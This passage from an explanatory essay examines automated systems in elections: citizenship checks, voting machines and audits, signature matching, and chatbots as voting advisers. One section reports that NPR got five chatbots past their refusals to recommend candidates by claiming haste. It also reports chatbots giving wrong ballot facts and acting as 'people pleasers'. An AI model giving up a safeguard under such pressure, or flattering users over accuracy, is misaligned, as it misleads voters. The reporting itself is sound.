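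Texas sent the names to the counties rather than ordering an immediate suspension. It told them to investigate, write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm, and remove people who did not respond. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a letter to a man named Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become a citizen as a teenager more than a decade earlier. He had 30 days to send proof or lose his registration, though he could regain it later by showing the documents. As in the Australian and Michigan welfare schemes, the person the computer had flagged had to supply the evidence.

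Texas already had proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, requires that proof from people who register to vote when they get a licence. The secretary of state's office told The Texas Tribune that it had not checked the 2,724 names against the department's records before sending them out. Some counties checked the records themselves. Travis County found that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the department, and Potter County found the same for three of its nine.

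In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson, wrote to federal officials to make sure they were using the most accurate data (Contreras, 2026, *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*). In July her office told counties to reinstate anyone they had removed who had already shown the state proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). The state could have checked its records for that proof nine months earlier.

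### Clerks who checked the files

Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, had heard that SAVE might be inaccurate before her list of 74 names arrived. The second person on the list had a registration form initialled by one of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. On a group call, other Missouri clerks said they had recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The election board in the city of St. Louis did not suspend anyone, on its lawyer's advice. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties told the speaker of the state House in a letter that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. Lennon said she would not remove voters purely because SAVE had flagged them.

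Unlike most students in the flight simulator, these clerks checked the automated result against other information. They had several advantages over the students: the lists were short, the forms were in the office, and some clerks knew the people by sight. Many also had years of experience with registration and doubted that a federal database could be better than their own files. A city clerk with thousands of flagged strangers to check would find it much harder to spot a mistake.

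The reports may also make clerks look more sceptical than they were. A clerk who suspends everyone on the list without opening a file is unlikely to call a reporter, and nobody has published a count of the clerks who suspended voters this way. In Texas, some clerks took no action while they waited for clearer instructions. Others sent notices straight away because they did not know how to investigate, and some of these declined to remove people who did not reply. Frank Phillips in Denton County did remove them because the state had told him to, although his "gut feeling" was that more of the flagged voters were citizens than not. His removals were not automation bias, because he doubted the output and was following instructions.

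### Who is responsible for a wrong flag

The administration defends SAVE by arguing that it only supplies information and that states decide what to do with it. Sauer argued that "SAVE does not disqualify any voter" and that it never reports that someone is not a citizen, only that it sometimes cannot confirm that they are. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, made the same point to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. The agreements that states sign support his point. The 12 that ProPublica read require officials to take further steps to verify a result and then, if necessary, to contact the voter. Missouri itself decided to suspend people before checking.

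But states could not investigate what DHS had not told them, and the department released results before it had added the passport data that would have corrected many of them. The distinction between an unconfirmed citizen and a noncitizen is also less clear than Sauer suggests. According to the judge's opinion, SAVE can return the answer "Lawful Permanent Resident", which a clerk would naturally take to mean that the voter is not a citizen. States also do not control all the consequences of a flag. Broderick told a conference that people whom SAVE identifies as noncitizens are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

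The Texas secretary of state's office had a similar defence. Its spokesperson said it had not reviewed the results because it was not an investigative agency, so the job fell to the counties. Phillips, in turn, was following the state's instructions. Each office could point to another that was supposed to have checked, which left the voter to deal with the problem.

### The courts and the midterms

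In September 2025 the League of Women Voters and other groups sued to stop the rebuilt SAVE. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to block it because the groups had not shown it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their rolls through the system, and some of the League's members lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens. On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the new system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and ordered DHS to stop using it.

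The order mainly concerned how agencies share private data, so more accurate citizenship records alone would not have made the system lawful. The judge also criticised the agencies for using citizenship records they knew were unreliable. In July a court in Florida ordered DHS to restore some features for Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio, which had previously reached a settlement with the department.

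On September 25 the Supreme Court let the government use the rebuilt system again while the case continues. MPR News' *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) explains that federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election but allows decisions about individuals. The majority said the judge's order prevented the government from helping with those individual decisions before the midterms. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had ignored the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

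The ruling seems to have had little immediate effect. Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to matter. Stephen Richer's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal* (2026) argued that the ruling was unlikely to change election administration much and might slightly improve the accuracy of the rolls. Forty wrong flags per million voters will rarely decide an election, which supports Richer's view that the effect is small, but a citizen who cannot vote is harmed even if the race is not close.

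The 90-day limit stopped applying after the midterms, so states can again check whole rolls and remove people in bulk. The system's legality is still unsettled because the Supreme Court's order is only temporary. The Court is also due to decide this term whether the 90-day limit protects noncitizens on the rolls. If it does not, states could run mass checks in the last weeks before an election, when a wrongly flagged citizen has the least time to find a naturalisation certificate.

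### A better use for SAVE

The Bipartisan Policy Center thinks SAVE is useful for confirming that people are eligible, but poor as the only test of citizenship. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that its noncitizen results "need to be carefully vetted with additional information". A state could use SAVE to clear most of its roll, then spend a few days comparing the remaining names, about 180 per million voters, with licence records and registration forms before writing to anyone.

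In a second report, the Center proposed replacing SAVE for voter citizenship checks with Help America Vote Verification, which Social Security created in 2004 to check new voters' details. The system does not currently check citizenship, and the Center wants Congress to authorise it to do so. That would settle the legal question and might make election officials trust the results more. But if the new check relied on the citizenship codes in Social Security's master file, it would misclassify the same naturalised citizens.

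## Machines that mark and count votes

Citizens whom SAVE wrongly flags usually find out when they receive a letter or a clerk turns them away, but voters cannot tell if a computer miscounts their ballots, because secret ballots do not have names on them. Election specialists have therefore looked for ways to use computers without having to trust them.

### The German ruling of 2009

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys, and the machines stored their votes electronically and added them up at the end of the day. After two people challenged the election, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that these machines were unconstitutional because neither voters nor officials could check what happened inside them.

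The court upheld the statute that allows voting machines but struck down the ordinance that set the conditions for their use. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

The Federal Constitutional Court held that official testing, seals and secure storage, which the machines' defenders had cited, cannot replace checks by citizens. Publishing the source code would not help much, because only specialists can evaluate it, and a recount by the machine would only add up the same stored votes again. The court insisted on checks by citizens because one faulty or altered program can change the votes on many machines at once, while large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of work and carries a high risk of discovery.

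The court did not rule out machines that print each vote for the voter to inspect, or scanners that read paper ballots. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with.

### Voters who did not read their printouts

Many American polling places use ballot-marking devices, a kind of machine the German court would accept. The voter chooses candidates on a touch screen and the device prints a paper ballot, which protects the voter only if they read it before feeding it into a scanner.

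*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald et al., 2020) tested whether people notice when a voting machine prints a different vote from the one they chose. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The ballot had 13 contests from the 2018 midterms. On every printout, the machine changed the participant's vote in one contest.

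| Prompt | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| Told after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked after printing if they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
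| List of candidates to vote for, and asked if they had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

In an exit survey, 7.8% of the participants who had received no prompt correctly named the altered contest. The groups were small, and only the last one reported errors at a significantly higher rate than people with no prompt. The task was also unusual because the list gave participants a random set of candidates to compare with the printout, so voters who bring their own notes might do less well.

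Most of these voters made something like an omission error. The machine reported no problem, so they missed one, as the flight-simulator students missed events that their aid did not announce. The parallel is imperfect because the printout was wrong, and voters acted on it by putting it in the scanner. Bernhard and colleagues compare the voters' lapse to what psychologists call a post-completion error, in which people skip a step that comes after they have achieved their main goal. After choosing their candidates, people feel that they have voted. One participant, asked about reviewing the printout, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." The experiment had no group whose ballots a human clerk filled in, so it can't show whether people check a machine less than they would check a person.

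Voters can spot altered ballots when they try. Kortum and colleagues' *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022) required participants to compare their ballots with a list, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. An earlier experiment with 108 people, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore's *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), had reached the same conclusion, that most people can check their ballots but do not. Voters in real polling places seem no more careful than those in mock ones. Verified Voting, an American election-security group, describes a study in which half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots, and the rest looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds.

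Voters understandably skip checking the printout, since reading it takes a minute and the machine has almost certainly printed it correctly. But when everybody reasons this way, an attack can succeed almost unnoticed. Suppose a million people vote and the margin is 5,000 votes, or 0.5%. An attacker has to switch 2,500 votes from one candidate to the other, and more to replace any that voters catch and correct. If voters catch 6.6% of the altered ballots, the attacker must alter about 2,680, and about 180 people complain. Poll workers across a state could easily put these complaints down to forgetful voters. If voters catch 86%, the attacker must alter almost 18,000 ballots, and more than 15,000 people complain.

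The attack is much harder if few people use the machines. In Maryland, most voters mark paper by hand and 1.8% used a ballot-marking device. An attacker there would have to alter such a large share of the printed ballots that even inattentive voters would make a noticeable number of complaints. Bernhard and colleagues therefore consider hand-marked ballots the safest choice until someone shows that voters check printed ones.

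### Software independence

The Nedap machines lacked a property that computer scientists call software independence. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. The software may still contain errors, but something outside it would expose an error that changed the winner.

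Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, argues that software independence is a more realistic aim than proving that the software is correct, because programmers can write far more complicated programs than anyone can verify. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots is software-independent because people can count the same ballots. However good its code is, a machine that stores votes only in its memory is not software-independent.

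Rivest also distinguishes systems by whether officials can correct a detected error without another election. They can in a strongly software-independent system, such as one with hand-marked ballots, where the paper still shows what voters chose. A weakly software-independent system only lets them detect the error.

Ballot-marking devices pass Rivest's test only if enough voters notice misprints, as he assumes. The Ann Arbor experiment calls that assumption into question. Even voters who do notice cannot prove that the machine printed the wrong name, and nobody can tell which of the uncorrected ballots are wrong. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the only option might be to hold the election again.

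### How a risk-limiting audit works

A paper trail is no use if nobody looks at it. Counting every ballot by hand would settle the matter but is slow and expensive. In a risk-limiting audit, people check a random sample of ballots and continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe the procedure:

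1. Officials confirm that nobody has added, removed or altered paper ballots since the vote. Without this step, the audit "might be mere theater".
2. They list every batch of ballots and how many it contains, so that each ballot has a number.
3. They set a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the reported winner actually lost.
4. They roll dice in public and enter the digits into a published program, which picks the ballots to examine. Anyone can run the program to check the selection.
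5. They fetch those ballots, read them, and compare each one with the computer's record of that ballot.
6. They stop if the sample gives strong enough evidence. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all, and the hand count then replaces the computer's result.

The computer's records must be fixed before anyone rolls the dice, or a cheat could correct the records of the chosen ballots.

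The size of the sample depends mainly on the diluted margin, m, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. With a 10% risk limit, the audit can stop after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4a + 7b) / m,

where a is the number of sampled ballots on which the computer overstated the winner's lead by one vote, for example by missing a vote for the loser, and b is the number on which it overstated the lead by two, by giving the loser's vote to the winner. (Errors that hurt the winner shorten the audit slightly, and the formula here leaves them out.)

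Suppose 100,000 people vote. The winner gets 50,000 votes, the runner-up gets 48,000, and 2,000 ballots are blank. The diluted margin is 2%, so the audit can stop after 4.8 / 0.02 = 240 ballots if they all match. A single error raises that number to 310 if the machine missed a vote for the loser, or to 590 if it switched a vote from the loser to the winner.

A random sample of 240 ballots can be enough to check a count of 100,000. If the reported winner did not really win, the computer must have overstated the lead by at least 2,000 votes. That would take at least 1,000 wrong records, or 1% of the ballots, because each can add at most two votes to the lead, by switching a vote from the loser to the winner. The chance that 240 random draws miss all 1,000 is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, just under the risk limit. If each error changed the lead by less, there would have to be more errors, and the sample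 would be more likely to include one. The total number of ballots doesn't matter, so 240 would also be enough for ten million ballots with the same diluted margin.

A 10% risk limit means that if the computer named the wrong winner, the audit has at most a 10% chance of failing to correct the result. This is not the overall chance that the wrong person takes office. The audit cannot overturn a correct result if people read the ballots accurately. Officials who find 10% too high can choose 1%, which roughly doubles the sample.

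Many voting systems do not keep a record that can be matched to each paper ballot. Officials can still audit the result by drawing ballots at random and checking whether the winner is ahead in the sample, as in an opinion poll. In a close race where the winner has 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect this polling audit to need about 3,860 ballots, while a comparison audit, which checks ballots against their records, would need about 120. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), halving the margin roughly doubles the work in a comparison audit but quadruples it in a polling audit.

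It is debatable whether these audits would satisfy the German court. Anyone can watch the dice and read the ballots, but a citizen who cannot follow the argument about 0.99²⁴⁰ has to trust someone else's judgment that 240 is enough. The argument is still easier to explain than a voting machine's source code, and because the ballots are on paper, a citizen who distrusts statistics can ask for a full hand count.

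### The case for machines, and Brazil's

Advocates of the German machines expected lower costs, fewer accidentally invalid votes, fewer counting errors and faster results, though the court noted that hand counts in Germany already produce preliminary results within hours. Ballot-marking devices also help people who cannot see or mark a paper ballot, and they can display a ballot in several languages.

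Brazil has gained the most from voting machines. Its voters type a candidate's number, see a photograph and press a button to confirm. In 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters had the machines. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and below that threshold and found that the machines cut blank and invalid votes by more than a tenth of turnout. Most of the voters who benefited had little education and had struggled with a paper ballot that required writing. In the close presidential runoff of 2022, officials could name the winner about three hours after voting ended.

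The machines keep no paper record of individual votes. Each machine prints its totals when voting ends, so anyone can check that officials added up the totals correctly. Nobody can use these printouts to check that a machine recorded each vote correctly, so officials rely on inspections of the software and on test votes with randomly chosen machines. This makes the system software-dependent by Rivest's definition.

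President Jair Bolsonaro claimed without evidence that the machines were open to fraud, and demanded printed votes. In August 2021 deputies voted 229 to 218 for the proposal, short of the 308 votes needed for a constitutional amendment. Opponents argued that printers would jam, endanger ballot secrecy and give losing candidates a pretext for endless disputes. Bolsonaro's claims were false, and nobody has shown that the machines ever changed a result, but paper would have given election officials a better answer to him. The German court thought elections must be checkable partly so that officials can refute unjustified suspicion.

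India's voting machines print a slip, which the voter sees behind glass for a few seconds before it drops into a box. Officials count the slips from five randomly chosen polling stations in each state-assembly constituency, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a count of all the slips. The number of stations stays the same however close the race is. In a hypothetical constituency where five of 250 machines were faulty, the check would include at least one faulty machine only about 10% of the time. A risk-limiting audit would examine more slips when the margin was small.

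### Signatures on postal ballots

About 30 American states compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file, and some large counties use software for this. People's signatures change with age, illness and haste, and the one on file may have been written on an electronic pad at a licensing office. The US Election Assistance Commission reported that states rejected 0.8% of returned postal ballots in the 2020 election, about a third of them for mismatched signatures.

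Forged signatures, like noncitizens on the voter rolls, are rare, so even signature-matching software with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million ballot envelopes include 100 forgeries, and the software flags 90% of the forgeries and 2% of the genuine signatures. It will flag 90 forgeries and about 20,000 genuine signatures.

The harm a flag does depends on what happens next. In 2020, Clark County, Nevada, let its software accept signatures but not reject them. The software accepted about 30%, and staff examined the rest. Republicans sued, partly because the county had lowered the score required for a match, but a judge refused to stop the process. This arrangement protects honest voters from being rejected by a machine, but nobody checks the forgeries that the software accepts. Staff may also judge a signature more harshly when they know the software found no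 match. A county could reduce that influence by mixing in some accepted signatures without telling staff which ones they are.

An audit of the count cannot correct either kind of error. Auditors sample only counted ballots, which excludes rejected ones, and officials cannot find an accepted ballot again once they separate it from its envelope. The best check is to ask the voter, and many states let voters confirm a disputed signature after election day. As with the citizenship checks, this works only if the letter arrives in time and the voter replies.

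### American audits in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to change its voluntary standards to discourage ballots that store votes in a barcode. Some ballot-marking devices print a voter's choices both as text and as a code that the scanner reads but the voter cannot. Auditors who read the text would catch a code that disagreed with it, but not text that was wrong when it was printed.

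All 50 states now check their results after an election, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, but many do not use risk-limiting audits. Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026) reports that Texas held its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and that state officials said 16 states already use them. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to choose ballots from races that included the US Senate contest, which the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points. Critics wanted a full hand count, and the activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit".

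The dice only choose which ballots to check, and rolling them in public makes it hard for officials to steer the audit away from a problem. With a 12-point margin, an audit that compared individual ballots with their records would need to check only about 40 ballots if they all matched. Another critic wanted officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses as well, but an audit of the count can show only who got the most votes, not whether everyone who voted was eligible.

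Georgia ran a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the 2026 midterms. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that people counted more than a million ballots by hand. The number is probably so large because Georgia has audited whole batches instead of single ballots. Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for the state's 2022 audit, which covered more than 231,000. A 99.98% match would leave little doubt about a race decided by two points, but some doubt about one decided by 0.01%.

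Georgia also audited images of the ballots from its June runoff. The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) presents the result as a point in favour of machines. The result is fair evidence that machines prevent stray and ambiguous marks. But the audit could not show that the machines had printed what voters chose, because an altered printout would also look clear in an image.

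### Where a right answer exists

These methods work because a count has a right answer that people can find without the computer. Officials still have to agree in advance how to read a half-filled oval, and Lindeman and Stark note that an audit assumes each ballot has a correct interpretation. With those rules, two people with opposite politics will usually read a ballot the same way.

Some of the welfare decisions could also be checked against records, since payslips can prove what a person earned. Australia's welfare department even checked averaged debts by hand, in something like an election audit, but ignored the result. An election audit is harder to ignore because its rules can require officials to keep counting when the sample casts doubt on the outcome.

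Nobody can audit a bail decision this way. No document records what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how many unnecessary detentions one prevented crime is worth. An agency could still draw 240 bail files at random and have experts review them, but the experts would be comparing the risk score with their own opinions.

Rivest points out that a voting machine could influence voters by displaying one candidate's name slightly brighter. Software independence does not cover this, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. Every ballot would still match its voter's choice, so a hand count would not reveal the influence.

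## Chatbots that advise voters and systems that would vote for them

Millions of voters ask software which party to vote for. Since the 2000s they have mostly used online questionnaires called voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer. Some now ask chatbots instead, and a few researchers and candidates want software to make political decisions on citizens' behalf.

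### How a questionnaire picks a party

The user responds to a list of political statements, and the program compares the answers with each party's positions. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, imitate such a tool with the formula

match with party j = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position and wᵢ is how much the issue matters to the voter. Complete agreement scores zero. Each disagreement lowers the score, and it counts for more on issues the voter cares about.

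In the invented example below, answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and every issue has the same weight.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Build nuclear power stations | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Admit fewer asylum seekers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total of the differences | | 3 | 2 |
| Total of the squared differences | | 3 | 4 |

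Party B is closer if the program adds up the differences, but Party A is closer if it squares them first. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than two small ones. Some voters weigh disagreements that way and others don't, so neither measure is a mistake.

The list of statements matters just as much. Suppose the designers add "Ban new petrol cars", and the voter and Party A both answer 4 while Party B answers 2. Party A now wins on the simple total as well, with 3 against Party B's 4, because the lower total wins. If the designers keep the original list but the voter marks asylum as twice as important as the other issues, the two parties tie.

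These tools are therefore no more neutral than a fraud score, but their makers usually publish the method. A party that thinks the statements favour a rival can complain, and a voter can see which answers lowered a party's score.

### The Dutch test of October 2025

Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots as voting advisers. According to its *AP warns* (2025), it compared four chatbots with two questionnaires, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Particle News identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and reports that the authority gave them simulated voter profiles based on the positions of Dutch parties.

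In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top recommendation was one of two parties. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, a green-left alliance. One chatbot named one of these two parties more than 80% of the time. According to the press release in Security Management, the chatbots almost never put BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK first.

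If the profiles had matched ten parties equally often, a good adviser would have named one of any given pair about 20% of the time. The distance measure is unlikely to explain the gap, because a voter who agrees with a party on everything is at distance zero from it under any formula. According to Particle News, the chatbots almost never suggested the centre-right CDA, even to profiles that matched its platform.

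The election result is a rougher comparison because the profiles were not a sample of the electorate. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won just under 30% of the vote. The chatbots seldom put the CDA or D66 first, but the CDA won nearly 12% and D66 narrowly won the election. The Jakarta Post (2025) quoted Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy head, as saying that chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids.

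### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The answers covered their views on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers, without details such as age or education, and told it to recommend a party to each person based on their views and priorities. According to their description, the files Gemini received also listed the party each person had voted for, which may have influenced some of the advice. The researchers then compared Gemini's recommendations with those of the formula above, using experts' estimates of where the parties stood.

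Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. When it disagreed, it usually chose another party on the same side of politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 19%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, and the formula to 5%.

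Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text. That could also explain the Dutch result, since the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were prominent parties on opposite sides, but neither study tested the idea. The direction of the error also seems to vary. Atkinson and Saproza cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5, predicting how Germans had voted in 2017, overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. A correction that helped one model might therefore make another worse.

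In just over half of cases, Gemini's advice still matched voters' views better than their own votes did. It named the party they had chosen in about a third, and a worse match in about 12%. This comparison favours Gemini, because the researchers scored only the three issues they had told it to consider. The voters may also have cared about pensions, Ukraine or who would become chancellor.

The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Advice could help these people most, but conventional questionnaires mainly attract voters who are already interested. The least interested voters are probably also the least likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

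### Refusals and factual errors in 2026

Many chatbots have instructions not to recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and all but Gemini then gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative.

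None of the five chatbots gave the independent voter a list. The other two voters could probably have guessed most of theirs from the party labels on the ballot, so the chatbots helped the voters who needed help least. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke a particular response. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were based only on the criteria in the prompts.

Chatbots also got basic facts about the ballot wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The guides left out the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that included a district named the wrong one, so only about 41% of all the guides named the right district. Before the Welsh parliamentary election, the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice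 in run-up to election* likewise found that chatbots gave wrong constituencies and named candidates who would not be on the ballot.

Other error rates vary because the questions differ. *Bot Mutiny* describes a study that found errors or outdated information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote, and in 5.9% the error could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving.

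A voter can check what a chatbot says about their congressional district against an official sample ballot in a minute. Voters have no comparable way to check whether a chatbot's recommendations lean toward the AfD, because each voter sees one answer and the pattern only appears across thousands of answers.

### How many voters ask

In October 2026, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is about 3% of all adults.

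The figures are higher when survey questions are broader. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

These surveys measure how many people ask, but there is much less evidence on how many follow the answer. The press has described individual cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Los Angeles voter facing dozens of local contests photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and called the chatbot "kind of a people pleaser".

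Johnson had noticed that if a chatbot adapts its answers to the user, it may never give an unwelcome one. The officials in earlier experiments did not face this problem, since a caseworker prone to selective adherence still sees scores that don't fit their beliefs and has to discount them. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that a voter using such a chatbot can come away more confident without having learned much.

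### Augmented democracy

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen has a personal software agent that learns their political preferences and helps them take part in decisions on individual policies, or takes part for them. In an election, someone who likes one party's tax policy and another's climate policy has to choose between the parties, but an agent could support each policy separately.

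Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict which policy proposals people prefer. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had used a website that showed them pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 proposals.

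*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama 2 got 76.7% right, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%.

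The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals over one that was not in his programme, the bundle rule predicted 71% of the choices and every model at least 80%. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the bundle rule cannot do.

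This is good evidence that party loyalty leaves out much of what people want. It is weaker evidence for a personal agent, because the models had no data on the volunteers' own choices. They based their predictions on age, education and political orientation, so two volunteers with the same details would have got the same predictions. An agent with data on its owner's past choices might do better, and so might current models, which are far more capable than these six.

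All six models were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. Unequal accuracy can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 550 of 1,000 citizens oppose a proposal and 450 support it, and the agents correctly predict the votes of 70% of the opponents and 80% of the supporters. The agents cast 360 correct votes in favour and another 165 by mistake, so the proposal passes by 525 to 475.

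The models did more to improve estimates of what the whole group wanted. A random 5% of the volunteers matched the group's ranking of the proposals poorly, with an R² of about 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised the R² to about 75%. A government could use such predictions to make a small opinion survey more accurate without letting software cast anyone's vote.

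### AI Steve and VIC

In 2024 two candidates asked voters to give software a role in political decisions. One was Steve Endacott, a British businessman who stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could talk to an online avatar about policy, local volunteers would score the resulting ideas, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as they wished. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

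Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with ChatGPT, make the decisions. OpenAI cut off his access because its rules banned political campaigning. Miller received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3%.

The two plans differed more than the publicity suggested. AI Steve would mostly have collected opinions for people to judge, while VIC would have made the judgments itself. Both plans needed a human to hold the office, though Albania's government has since given an AI system the title of minister. As mayor, Miller would formally have been using decision support, but he had promised never to override it. The election results are weak evidence of what voters would think of a well-tested system, since unknown independents usually lose badly whatever they promise.

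### The case for a software delegate

The best argument for delegation is that citizens lack time. If a parliament holds 500 votes a year and a citizen needs half an hour to understand each one, direct democracy would take each citizen 250 hours a year. Few people would do it, and those who did would mostly be retired, wealthy or unusually keen on politics. Agents could let everyone else take part.

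One vote almost never changes an election, so a busy person has little selfish reason to study the parties. An agent could read every bill and alert its owner only to those that affect them or that it is unsure about.

Delegation should also be compared with the current system, in which most citizens leave these votes to a member of parliament who may never have asked their opinion and usually votes with the party. An agent may be wrong a quarter of the time, but the bundle rule was wrong more often in most of the Brazilian comparisons.

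### Consent and changes of mind

Even an agent that never made a mistake would face the objection that a vote authorises a government or a law, as well as showing what the voter wants. If a bank correctly predicts that a customer would accept a loan, the customer still hasn't taken one out. Likewise, a perfect prediction of how a citizen would vote doesn't establish that the citizen has agreed to anything.

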